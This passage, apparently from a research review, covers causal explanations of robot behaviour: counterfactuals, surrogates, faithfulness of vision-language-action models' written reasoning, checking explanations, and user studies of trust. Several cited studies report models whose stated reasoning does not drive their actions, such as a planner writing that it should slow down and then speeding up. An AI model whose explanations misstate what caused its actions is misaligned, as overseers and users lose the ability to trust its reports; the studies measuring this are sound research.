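He also says he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) argues that the two main theories in this tradition violate a principle that a sound theory should respect. The dispute matters little for ordinary explanations of robot actions, because every version agrees with the but-for test whenever that test finds a single cause. It matters more after an accident, when several safeguards may have failed or stood idle and people want to know which to blame.

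### Chance

When outcomes involve chance, a change may make the foil likely without guaranteeing it. Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency quantify this for single cases. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in a case where the cause and the outcome both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in a case where neither occurred, introducing the cause would have produced the outcome.

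In one simulated situation, for example, the stacking robot's cubes fell 42 per cent of the time from the higher drop and 9 per cent of the time from the lower one. If the robot made the same 100 attempts from both heights, with the same random errors, 42 cubes would fall from the higher drop and 9 from the lower one.

Of the 42 cubes that fell from the higher drop, at most 9 would also have fallen from the lower one, so at least 33 would have stayed on. The probability that the height was necessary for the fall is therefore between 79 per cent (33 of 42) and 100 per cent. Of the 91 cubes that stayed on from the lower drop, between 33 and 42 would have fallen from the higher one, so the probability that the height was sufficient is between 36 and 46 per cent.

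The success rates alone can't give exact figures, because they don't show whether the same cubes fall from both heights. They still support a more careful explanation than "it fell because I dropped it from too high". The robot could say that the cube would probably have stayed on if dropped from lower down, and that most cubes stay on even from the height it used. This assumes the simulated rates hold for the real robot.

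These probabilities are also misleading when there is a backup. Suppose the delivery robot's program, when it works, always stops the robot, and the safety circuit works 99 times in 100.

| | Probability of necessity | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The program's command to stop | 1% | 100% |
| The circuit's being connected | 0% | 99% |

The figures are almost the same for both, although the program alone determined the outcome. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, make the same objection with the example of a bank that rejects most women without checking their credit. When the bank rejects a woman this way and her credit happens to be bad, Pearl's measures assign about as much responsibility to her credit as to her gender.

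Their solution combines these probabilities with Halpern's test. It checks whether the outcome would have persisted with the suspected cause left alone and whether it would have changed without that cause, while holding other variables at their actual values. Halpern looks for any set of held variables that reveals a dependence, whereas Urbaniak and colleagues draw sets at random and average the results into a graded score. They prove that under certain conditions the score is positive exactly when the suspected cause counts as a cause under Halpern's definition.

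Sampling also makes larger models manageable. Given an hour on inexpensive hardware, an exact search for actual causes ran out of time at 17 variables. The sampling method ran on models of roughly 73 to 145 variables, and at 89 variables it still identified causes correctly 85 per cent of the time. All of these models are smaller than Love and colleagues' model of the memory exercise.

The method can miss a cause that shows up only when one rare combination of variables is held fixed. The analyst also chooses the probability of drawing each combination, so two analysts with the same model could give the program and the circuit different scores. The method needs a full probabilistic model that can simulate counterfactuals, and few robots have one. Urbaniak and colleagues tried it on small invented cases, an epidemic model, and a company's automated valuation model, but not on a robot.

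## Explaining robots whose controllers are learned

The causal models described so far start from written rules, such as "stop if anything is closer than 50 centimetres". A learned controller, usually a neural network, has no such rules. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's actions are good enough. An engineer can print all of these numbers, but none is labelled "distance to the trolley".

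Someone can still test counterfactuals when a neural network controls the robot, by changing the network's input, running it again and seeing which action comes out, but it is hard to decide what to change. Even a small camera image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 of them, and an explanation that the robot stopped because of one pixel would mean little to most people. An explanation needs variables that people understand, and researchers have tried several ways to supply them.

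### Good predictions from the wrong cause

Many robots learn by imitation, where a network learns to predict what a human expert did in each recorded situation. In 2019, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described a way this goes wrong, which they called causal confusion. In their example, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking so well that the network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the road.

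An invented example shows how well such a network can score. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes ten times for 20 frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether the brake was down one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver in 980 frames, or 98 per cent. A car that follows this rule will never brake, because the light is off at the start and only braking would turn it on.

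The network would drive better with the dashboard hidden, even though it would have less information. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs hidden, then used trial runs or an expert's answers to find which inputs to hide.

When two of a network's inputs always change together, as the instruction and camera viewpoint did for the robot arm, a model fitted to the network's behaviour cannot show which one the network uses. To find out, the engineer has to change one without the other, for example by painting the light out of an image in which the driver is braking.

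### A readable stand-in for the network

A surrogate is a simpler model that an engineer fits to a network's inputs and outputs, to read in place of the network. In *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) use a linear model tree as the surrogate. Each branch compares one input with a threshold, and each end point has a linear formula for the action. They fitted one tree to a network that balances a pendulum and another to a network that docks a vessel. The docking network uses eight measurements of the vessel's position and speed to control three thrusters.

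A surrogate's explanations may not be true of the network it imitates. Gjærum and colleagues avoid this problem by using the surrogate tree only to search. Their program finds a nearby state in which the tree gives a different action, feeds that state to the network, and reports what the network does there, so the resulting counterfactual is true of the network. Finding one took 0.21 seconds on average for the pendulum and 0.036 seconds for the vessel, which is fast enough to use while the robot is running.

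If the tree fits badly, the search may miss a closer counterfactual, or it may pick a state in which the network doesn't produce the foil the person asked about. Engineers reusing the method should also check the printed formula for a requested foil. It subtracts the distance to that foil, so minimizing it would push the answer away from the foil.

The counterfactual state may also be physically impossible. The pendulum's network receives the horizontal and vertical positions of the free end as separate inputs. Changing only one of them nearly always moves the end off its circle, which describes a pendulum of a different length. Gjærum and colleagues solved this by building a tree on the pendulum's angle, but they expect the vessel to be much harder because its inputs depend on one another in more complicated ways. The method lacks an environment model, which would rule out combinations of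 inputs that can't occur.

### A causal graph learned from behaviour

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns a causal graph from records of a trained agent's behaviour. Experts first choose features that people can understand. In MicroRTS, a simple strategy game, these are the numbers of each type of unit on each side. For every ordered pair of features, the program estimates how much raising the first would change the second at the next step, adjusting for the remaining features. It draws an arrow from the first to the second if at least 97.5 per cent of its estimates for that pair fall on the same side of zero.

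The graphs were tested by predicting the agent's actions from the features with arrows into the action. In a small version of the strategy game, these predictions were right 86.0 per cent of the time, compared with 80.3 per cent for an ordinary decision tree. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, the decision tree predicted better, at 94.1 per cent against 91.4. The test included only cases in which the method had found some cause for the action.

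Eight experienced strategy-game players also predicted what would happen next in MicroRTS. They gave 8 correct answers out of 8 with the causal graph, and 4 out of 8 when they had no graph but had an importance score for each feature and could look back at earlier states. Zhang and colleagues call this study exploratory, and eight answers per condition are too few to show how large the benefit is.

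The brake-light example shows why good predictions are not enough here. The program learns from games that the agent played in its own way, and its adjustments work only if the chosen features include every common cause. Zhang and colleagues assume that they do. They describe the graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour, not as a record of its internal reasoning.

The graphs also mix the agent's design with its environment. An arrow from barracks to light units partly reflects a rule of the game, since only barracks can produce light units. An engineer who has the network could check any arrow into an action by changing the feature it starts from in the input and rerunning the network. None of the tests involved a physical robot.

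### Editing the camera image

For a robot that acts on camera images, a counterfactual can be another image. Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, train a network to generate images that differ little from the original, look realistic, and make the controller produce a chosen output.

Researchers tested edited images as explanations on a PR2 robot whose arm had to cross a table by moving from object to object, and could not cross a gap wider than a set limit. In one scene, the arm stopped short of its target, a red cube. The edited image showed a green cube in the gap. When the researchers changed the real scene to match, the arm reached the target. This trial is an intervention on the world, so it is better evidence than the edited image alone.

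The PR2's controller was hand-written, and Smith and Ramamoorthy trained a network to imitate it so that they could apply their method. We therefore know that the correct explanation is that the gap was too wide. The edited image fits that explanation, but it also fits a controller that needs one more object on the table, or one that looks for something green. Telling these apart would require further edits, such as placing a green cube away from the gap.

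Their other robot, a simulated Husky wheeled vehicle, did have a learned controller, which predicted where a human operator would drive over the next five seconds. When the researchers requested a different path through a scene with a barrier, the method edited the image to show two barriers with a gap between them. The predicted path moved closer to the requested one but did not match it, because the demonstrations contained no scene with a barrier on only one side. The method keeps its edits close to scenes it has learned from, so it may work worst in unfamiliar scenes, where people are most likely to want an explanation.

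### Intervening inside the network

An engineer with full access to a network can also intervene on its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. Suppose a delivery robot with a learned controller stops for a trolley. The engineer runs the network on an image with the trolley and on one of the same corridor without it, and saves the activations from both. Then she reruns the trolley image but replaces some of the activations with those from the empty corridor. If the network now outputs a command to drive on, the activations she replaced carried information that made the robot stop.

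Changing a network's activations can reveal things that editing the image can't, such as whether the network uses the same activations to stop the robot for a trolley as for a person. But the activations have no labels. A group that responds to trolleys may also respond to door frames, so "the network detected a trolley" is the engineer's interpretation. The changed activations may also form a combination that the network never produces by itself, in which case the result is weak evidence of how it normally works.

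Backups also complicate tests of learned controllers, as they did with the delivery robot's safety circuit. If another part of the network can also make the robot stop, overwriting the activations that made it stop may not change what it does.

### Reasons written before acting

Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many recent ones first describe the scene and what to do next in writing, then use this text as part of the input for producing the movement. The text can therefore affect the action, unlike an explanation that a language model writes from the log of a hand-written controller. According to *HALO* (2026), other models generate goal images or videos to guide the movement.

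In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) had their model break an instruction into subtasks and then write steps that refer to the scene and the robot's own state, such as the positions of nearby objects and the gripper. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* that the training text usually comes from other AI models, which annotate recordings of robot movements. The text is therefore an outside account of why a recorded movement made sense. The network learns to write similar text and then produce the movement, but this training does not force it to base the movement on the text.

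NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduces a driving model trained on "chain of causation" data. People and automatic labelling produce this data, which contains written reasoning that links each driving decision to its causes in the scene. Training on these labels can teach a network to write about the right kinds of causes, but it does not by itself ensure that the network's written reasoning causes its driving.

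In a causal model of such a network, the image can affect the movement both directly and through the text. If the effect is only direct, the text can be sensible and accurate but have no effect on what the robot does. To test this, researchers keep the image fixed and replace the text, which is the intervention do(text = new text).

### Rewriting the reasons

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran this test on DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. They used ten simulated tasks set in the same scene, so the image alone doesn't show which task to do. They corrupted a text by replacing each object's name with that of another object, so "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts in each of four conditions.

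| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | The model's own, written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | What the model writes when given the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same instructions and starting scenes but differ in the reasoning text. Restoring the correct text raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, with gains in all ten tasks. The text was therefore a cause of the arm's movements. Trinh and colleagues had committed to this comparison before they ran the last condition.

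They had also predicted that the correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the gap was 38 points. The swapped instruction may still have affected the movement directly, or the conflict between the two texts may have disrupted it. They did not try an empty text, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from adding the right words and how much from removing the wrong ones. Their method of inserting text also differs slightly from how the model normally runs, and they did not measure how this affects success.

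The second row gives reason to doubt that such text explains the robot's actions. The robot completed the correct task in about three-quarters of the attempts while its reasoning named the wrong objects, many of which were not in the scene. The researchers inspected five attempts. In three, the text named an absent object and the robot succeeded. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot acted on that and failed.

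Correct text made a difference of 47.8 points when the instruction was wrong, but only 20.8 when the instruction was right. The instruction and the text seem to partly back each other up, so a test that changes only one of them can understate its influence. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene or the task's fixed form already determines more of what the robot should do, swapping the objects in the text lowered performance by only 3.2 to 6.2 points.

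Results differ for other models. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which researchers gave a model called GraspVLA an instruction for one task and reasoning text for another. It did the task in the reasoning text 94.2 per cent of the time and never the one in the instruction. Trinh and colleagues also report that deleting or corrupting the written plan of another model, CoTinyVLA, lowered its success rate. In an experiment by Zawalski and colleagues, rewriting the reasoning text based on human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent.

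### Some statements matter and others do not

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, corrected mistakes in the reasoning instead of introducing them. They left the robot's own network unchanged and trained a separate one to predict, as a model writes its reasoning, whether that reasoning will turn out correct. When the separate network predicts a mistake, it steers the model towards better wording. Another AI model judged which reasoning was correct.

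They applied this to Alpamayo 1.5, a later model in NVIDIA's series, and to DeepThinkVLA.

| | Alpamayo 1.5 (driving) | DeepThinkVLA (robot arm) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning before steering | 75.9% | 69.3% of claims about what the arm is holding |
| Correct reasoning after steering | 90.0% | 90.2% of those claims |
| Effect on performance in simulation | 30.4% lower collision rate in difficult scenes | Little change in task success |

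The difficult driving scenes were those in which the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route. Because the researchers picked scenes where the car had done badly, it would probably have done somewhat better on a second try even without steering. Steering also beat a method that writes four texts and uses the best, which is a fairer comparison because that method had the same advantage.

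In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 generated text that gave the green light for traffic going straight as the reason to accelerate, although the car was about to turn left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the text was corrected, the model planned to slow to a stop. Because the plan depended on the text, the original text was a largely faithful explanation of a bad decision, even though it cited the wrong signal.

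In its reasoning, DeepThinkVLA wrote that it was holding the cream cheese when it was not. Correcting this claim hardly changed the arm's next movements. The corrected text described the scene more accurately but explained the arm's movements no better. A developer who judges reasoning only by its accuracy could therefore make a robot's explanations more convincing without making them more faithful.

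Trinh and colleagues also used DeepThinkVLA and found that the text did affect the movement. The two results are compatible because the experiments changed different statements. The name of the object affects how the arm moves, while a claim about whether the arm is holding it seems to have little influence. Trinh and colleagues also found that swapping object names did more damage than shuffling the sentences or reversing words for directions. Engineers should therefore test each kind of statement separately, and a robot's explanations should leave out those that don't affect its movements.

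### When the words and the movement disagree

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves a robot's performance from reasoning that is faithful. It compares Alpamayo before and after a further round of training, using 200 driving samples. The later version often planned a more accurate path even when its reasoning was no better or was worse, so better driving is weak evidence that the reasoning has improved.

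They then trained their own planner with a second network, Pinocchio, that rewards consistency. Pinocchio checks, for instance, whether the description of the scene fits the image and whether the planned path fits the stated justification. The planner passed all five checks in 61.4 per cent of about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, compared with 43.4 per cent for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths. That second planner's paths were slightly more accurate.

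Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not establish faithfulness. A planner could pass every check and still compute its path without using the text. They also changed the scene by having an AI model add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 driving images. Each hazard should have changed both the reasoning and the path.

Their planner's path responded properly to the hazard in 21 of 66 scenes (31.8 per cent), and its reasoning did so in 12 (18.2 per cent). Both responded properly, with the reasoning giving the hazard as the cause of the manoeuvre, in only 5 scenes (7.6 per cent). The text therefore failed to explain the manoeuvre correctly in 16 of the 21 scenes where the path responded properly.

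Alpamayo 1.5 got both right in 4.6 per cent of cases, so the reported 1.6-fold improvement is the difference between five scenes and three. The images were artificial, and an AI model also judged the responses, so these figures are rough at best. But the mismatches could matter a great deal to a passenger. When shown the painted cyclist, the planner trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up.

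## Checking that an explanation is true of the robot

If a robot drops a cup and explains that the cup was wet, most people will believe it, which makes the explanation plausible. It is faithful only if the wetness caused the drop. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who pointed out that an explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, "The arm did that because of where the camera was" sounds absurd, but it was largely true of the robot arm whose training had linked viewpoints to tasks.

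A convincing but false explanation can hide a fault. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes this point about language models and adds that nobody can directly observe how a model reaches its output. Researchers therefore measure faithfulness indirectly, using methods that rest on different assumptions. An engineer can read the rules of a robot's hand-written controller, but she still has to check that the explaining program applies them correctly and that the program's model of the surroundings is right.

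A useful check must be able to show that the explanation is wrong. An engineer cannot test "It stopped to be on the safe side", but can test "It would have driven on if the trolley had been 50 centimetres away" by moving the trolley to that distance. If the robot stays where it is, the explanation is false.

### Recovering a known cause

Love and colleagues test their explanations of behaviour trees by creating a difference in behaviour whose cause they already know. They call the test target recovery, and it works as follows:

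1. Run the robot from a default starting state and record what every part of the tree does.
2. Change one starting variable, the target, and run the robot again.
3. Find the first point at which the two runs differ.
4. Ask why the robot did what it did there in the second run rather than what it did in the first.
5. Check whether the target is among the reasons given.

Suppose the delivery robot starts one run 70 centimetres from a trolley and drives, then starts a second run 40 centimetres away and asks for room. The explanation of the second run should include the robot's starting position.

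Love and colleagues first ran the test on randomly generated trees with two, four or eight leaves, in simulated worlds with four, eight or twelve true-or-false variables. They then ran it on the memory exercise, which has 33 nodes and 26 variables. The default user had good attention, memory and reactions and no frustration. Each altered user differed in one respect, such as having no memory.

| | Random trees | Memory exercise |
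|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,800 | 200 |
| Comparisons in which behaviour differed | 687 | 196 |
| Targets recovered | 687 | 196 |
| Average time per question | 0.03 seconds | 0.52 seconds |
| Longest time | 0.37 seconds | 1.30 seconds |
| Average number of explanations | 3.7 | 9.7 |
| Largest number of explanations | 14 | 37 |

The program's list included the target every time, but the test gives full marks regardless of the target's position in the list. Questions about the frustrated user produced 1.1 explanations on average, because only one leaf of the tree uses the frustration level. Questions about the user with no memory produced an average of 18.6, so a caregiver would need another way to choose among them.

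### What a perfect score leaves open

A perfect score is close to guaranteed if the causal model is correct. The two runs start with a difference in one variable, so changing it back should restore the default behaviour, and the search tries that change along with all the others. A lower score would have revealed a bug in the program that builds the graph or searches it. The score is therefore a useful test of the program, but it provides very little evidence about whether an engineer's model of a real corridor or patient is right.

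In these experiments, the model's rules were designed to match those of the simulated world, and every case played out identically when rerun. The experiments did not include a physical robot or human users. Love and colleagues argue that researchers should establish that explanations are correct before testing them on people. This is reasonable, but showing that explanations are correct in the simulation does not show that they would be correct outside it.

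The same test would be more informative if one person wrote the causal model and another supplied the world it is tested against. For example, if an engineer had left out the arrow from the delivery robot's position to the gap, the explanation would omit the robot's starting point, which would reveal her mistake.

Target recovery can't reveal a false cause that appears alongside the true one. If she wrongly believes that a flashing light makes people clear the corridor, the robot may give both the trolley's position and its own failure to flash as reasons and still pass the test. The 1,113 comparisons on random trees in which nothing changed could help. If reversing a variable's starting value makes no difference to a run, no explanation of that run should name that change as sufficient by itself.

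### Language models given the same information

Love and colleagues ran two language models, phi4 and deepseek-r1:32b, on their own computer and asked them the questions from the memory exercise. They gave the models descriptions of the task, the tree and the causal links among the variables, along with the full log and examples of correct explanations. In one version of the prompt they requested a single reason, and in the other several explanations with counterfactuals.

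| | phi4, one reason | phi4, several | deepseek-r1:32b, one reason | deepseek-r1:32b, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target recovered | 6% | 20% | 45% | 53% |
| Reasons that named a real cause | 4% | 22% | 59% | 53% |
| Runs with an invented variable | 188 of 190 | 161 of 195 | 8 of 195 | 31 of 179 |
| Average time | 2.3 seconds | 4.3 seconds | 14.3 seconds | 23.8 seconds |

The first row makes a model that gives one reason look slightly worse than it is, because many questions had several correct answers and only one was the target. The second row counts as correct any cause that the search also found. By that measure, deepseek-r1:32b was still wrong about two times in five when asked for one reason. Some of the variables it invented had nearly the right name, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement", but others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", matched nothing in the task.

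These models are small, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and much stronger ones now exist. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) tested four of the stronger models on a simulated wheeled robot whose navigation software contained one or two deliberately inserted faults. Each model was given measurements of the faulty robot and a list of possible causes, but not the code. The measurements were enough to identify the cause if the model could work out what measurements each possible cause would produce.

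| | Correct from measurements alone | Correct with the simulator's output for every possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 of 94 | 94 of 94 |
| GPT 6.1 | 36 of 94 | 93 of 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 94 | 93 of 94 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27 of 94 | 89 of 94 |

The low scores in the middle column come mostly from the 50 tasks with two faults, on which no model got more than five right. The models may have named only one fault because they were not told in the prompt that a cause could consist of two. On the 44 tasks with one fault, the models were right 61 to 80 per cent of the time.

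The results in the right-hand column are less impressive than they look, because the simulator's output reduces the task to matching one row of a table, which a simple text comparison does perfectly. They still help show where the difficulty lies. When the models wrote their own predictions of what each cause would produce, the predictions were rarely right and did not detectably help. When Opus could ask the simulator about any cause, it solved every task. The models could compare predictions with measurements but could not reliably produce the predictions, which is what a causal model or simulator is for.

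*F4R* (2026) reports a more favourable result. GPT-5.5, equipped with a video-analysis tool, diagnosed 80 recordings of robots at tabletop tasks. In 69 of them, it matched the human annotators' reference answers on both the first step that went wrong and the underlying cause. Even where they agree, the annotators and the model could both be wrong if the cause isn't visible on video.

None of these experiments repeats Love and colleagues' comparison with a 2026 model, so the low percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would do when given the tree and log. Dan's results do support giving a language model a tool that computes counterfactuals instead of having it generate them itself. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) takes this approach by having a language model query a simulator before it explains what happened.

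### Using language models for the wording

Love and colleagues want to keep the search for causes in a program that tests every answer, and to use language models before and after the search. A language model could turn a spoken question into a formal one, shorten a list of 37 explanations and put the result into ordinary sentences. They concede that several language models with separate jobs might find causes better than their single prompt did, but they expect invented information to remain a problem.

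In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) split the work of explaining between a program that reasons by fixed logical rules and a language model. They tried this on a robot that inspects computer drives with a person. The program compared two runs of the task, and the language model reworded the comparison. The reworded text was shorter and easier to read, and an automatic score for similarity of meaning indicated that it had kept the original content.

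A reworded explanation can score as very similar to the original even when one changed word makes it false. For example, changing "lower" to "higher" in "It would have repeated the sequence if frustration had been 0.7 or lower" barely changes the wording, but one of the two versions is false. A program should therefore extract the variables, values and directions from the reworded sentence and compare them with the formal explanation. If any differ, the robot can use a fixed template instead.

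### Replaying the log

On a physical robot, the easiest check is to replay the log. The engineer feeds the recorded inputs to both the causal model and the version of the program that was running at the time, then compares each result with the recorded decision.

If the program makes a different decision when the logged inputs are replayed, the log is missing something that mattered, such as a setting or a value left over from earlier. If the decision varies between replays, chance or timing affects it, and a counterfactual computed from one replay is unreliable. If the replayed decisions match the log but the causal model's prediction does not, the model is wrong.

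Even a perfect replay tests the causal model only in situations that occurred. For example, the model might put the delivery robot's stopping limit at 45 centimetres when the program uses 50. The two would still agree at every reading below 45 and every reading of 50 or more. If the log has no reading in between, thousands of successful replays will not expose the error, and the robot may tell a nurse that 46 centimetres would have been enough for it to keep going. The engineer should also run both the model and the program on made-up readings, especially near the values used in explanations.

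### Staging the counterfactual

A replay tests only the robot's decisions, so testing its movements or people's responses requires setting up the situation the explanation describes, as Smith and Ramamoorthy did when they put a real cube where their edited image had one.

For the delivery robot, a porter would move the trolley back to 50 centimetres. The explanation fails if the robot still asks for room or does a third thing, such as turning round. The engineer also needs to repeat the original set-up. If the robot no longer asks for room with the trolley at 40 centimetres, something else has changed since the incident, and she can't tell from the test what made the difference. Next, she should alter something that the explanation leaves out, such as the trolley's colour. If that makes the robot drive on, the explanation has missed a cause.

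One trial is not enough when chance affects the outcome. A robot that succeeds 55 per cent of the time will succeed every time in about one in 20 sets of five trials. Even a long run of successes only estimates the success rate in similar cases and does not prove what would have happened in the original one. Some counterfactuals are too dangerous to test with people, so the engineer has to use a dummy or a simulator, which gives weaker evidence.

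### Seeding known faults

After a real failure, engineers may not know the true cause, so they can't check the explanation against it. They can avoid this problem by introducing faults deliberately. For example, they might weaken the gripper, put a weight inside an object or wrap it in slippery film, and then check whether the explanation matches the fault they introduced.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, made these three changes in a simulator to make a robot arm drop what it was lifting. They then trained simple programs to tell the causes apart. The best program using measurements of force and gripper position was right 98.6 per cent of the time. The best using camera images was right 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for always guessing the most common cause. The simulator's images may leave out visible clues that a real camera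 would catch, such as an arm sagging under a heavy load.

An explanation based on such images that confidently blames a weak grip should therefore be treated with suspicion. Pathak and Krishna gave the images to six small language models that accept pictures, and none did better than always guessing the most common cause. One model gave a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every dropped object. Another gave 100 every time, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. One model chose "cannot be determined" 100 per cent of the time when that option came last in the list, but only 3 to 6 per cent of the time when it came first. Confidence that never varies and answers that depend on the order of the options are both signs that the explanation does not come from the evidence. When given the force data as text, four of the six models did better than guessing the most common cause,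 though on only 35 test cases.

Combined faults are a harder test. In one of Dan's tasks, the wheeled robot steers back towards its route ten times too weakly and lacks a speed cap that should slow it down while it turns. It fails 6 of 21 test missions with only the weak steering, none with only the missing cap, and 16 with both faults.

Opus, working without the code, blamed only the steering. It dismissed the missing cap because the robot's top speed on a long straight was normal. But another line of the program also limits the top speed, so the measurement would have been normal with or without the cap. A measurement can rule out a cause only if that cause would have changed it, so the engineer should work out what result each cause would produce before she rules any out.

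A successful repair can't show that the explanation was complete. When Opus could edit the code, it corrected the steering but left the speed cap out, and the robot then passed every mission. The remaining fault has no effect until a later problem weakens the steering again. Across the 50 tasks with two faults, 49 of Opus's repairs passed all the checks, but only 17 removed both faults. More than half of the faults left behind were settings whose correct values were not in the documentation.

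### Testing the environment model on fresh data

The rules for the robot's surroundings need a separate test on data not used to build them, and more data from the same simulator is not enough. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro tested their cube-stacking model on simulated attempts held back from training, and its error was almost the same in every round. But its agreement with the two real robots was only about 70 per cent.

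The two robots' results matched each other more closely, at 85 per cent, although the robots had different arms and grippers. This suggests that much of the error came from the simulator rather than from either robot. An engineer who had tested only one robot could not have distinguished simulator error from a fault in that robot, and might have adjusted the gripper unnecessarily.

She can check such a model by grouping real attempts according to their predicted chance of success. Of 40 drops with a predicted chance of 85 per cent, about 34 should succeed, give or take two or three. If only 20 do, an explanation that recommends those drops is wrong for real cubes. The model is also suspect if most of its errors go in the same direction or cluster in one region, as they did for cubes dropped from higher up. If the outcome changes with something that has no arrow in the model, such as the cubes'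 colour, the graph itself needs correcting.

The fresh data should include conditions that the robot will meet but that were absent from the model's training data. One of Pathak and Krishna's image programs correctly identified, in 99.8 per cent of cases, why a robot had failed to put an object in a container. That figure fell to 60.5 per cent when the pictures were taken from camera angles not used in training. One of the deliberately introduced faults moved the container out of reach, and the program had learned where the container usually appeared in the picture, a position that changes with the camera angle.

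## Testing whether explanations help people understand and rely on a robot

An accurate explanation of a robot's action may not help the person who hears it. For example, a nurse may learn that a delivery robot stopped because its scanner read a distance of 40 centimetres, but still not know where it will stop tomorrow. To find out whether an explanation helped, researchers have to test the person who heard it as well as the robot.

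### What researchers can measure

Most studies use one or more of four measures.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Example with the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Ask what the robot will do in a new case | "Will it stop for a trolley 45 centimetres away?" |
| Satisfaction | Ask people to rate the explanation | "Was this explanation detailed enough?" |
| Stated trust | Ask people to rate the robot | "Is this robot dependable?" |
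| Reliance | Watch what people do | Does the nurse give it the blood samples or carry them herself? |

Asking people to predict a robot's behavior tests what they have understood, because their predictions can be wrong. Ratings of an explanation don't test this, since they have no right answer and a person can be fully satisfied with a false explanation.

People sometimes say they trust a robot less but rely on it just as much. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and others in which a robot behaved erratically and made strange requests. People rated the robot as less reliable and trustworthy because of its faults, but they were no less willing to do what it asked. They carried out most of its requests, including some that damaged property or gave away information. From a survey alone, they would have seemed suitably cautious.

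People may also rely on a system for reasons other than trust. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which covers AI help with fact-checking, notes that over-reliance can come from a simple error or from a wish to avoid responsibility for a decision.

Some researchers try to infer trust from how people move. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2025), people mixed chemicals with help from a robot arm and repeatedly chose which of two movements by the arm made them trust it more. A program predicted their choices with 84 per cent accuracy, using signs such as how much they watched the gripper, how far they moved and how quickly they reacted. This could spare people a questionnaire, but the signs are ambiguous, since a worried person may back away or may freeze. The program also does not assess whether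 a person's trust in the robot is justified.

### Why more trust is not a success in itself

Suppose the delivery robot reports 100 blocked doorways, and 80 of the reports are correct. Each time, a porter either accepts the report and sends the robot the long way round, or walks over to check. The porter should accept the correct reports and check the false ones. The table gives invented results for two explanations.

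| | Correct reports accepted (of 80) | False reports accepted (of 20) | Right choices (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Explanation A | 76 | 19 | 77 |
| Explanation B | 72 | 4 | 88 |

Explanation A produces the most reliance, and porters who heard it would probably give the robot the highest trust ratings. But they accept correct and false reports at the same rate, 95 per cent, so they have lost whatever ability they had to tell them apart. They choose correctly more often than before only because the robot is usually right. Explanation B leads to less reliance than A but is much better. A study can distinguish A from B only if the robot is sometimes wrong and the researchers count those cases separately.

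### The greeting robot in the university hall

Love and colleagues tested causal explanations on people who had just met the robot giving them. They left the greeting robot in a university entrance hall for eight hours a day over four days, and anyone who walked up to it could take a short test on its tablet. Of the 115 people who took it, the researchers excluded 23 who had interacted with the robot more than once, leaving 92. Most were probably science or engineering students.

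The robot showed each person a photograph taken when it made its last decision, with the people in view labeled by letter. The program had randomly assigned each person to one of three groups, and each group saw a different text with the photograph. The control group read only the robot's decision, such as "I tried to get Person A to talk to me." The second group also read a reason, such as "because they were looking at me." The third group read the decision, the reason and a counterfactual, for instance that the robot would have tried to get Person B to talk if Person A had not been looking.

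Everyone then imagined a newcomer, Bob, in the same scene, by default 2 metres from the robot and looking straight at it. The tablet showed a change to one fact about Bob, and people had to predict what the robot would do. They could choose from three possible decisions, one of them correct, or answer "I don't know". A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" 0. Guessing at random among the three decisions would score −0.33 on average.

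| What people read | People | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
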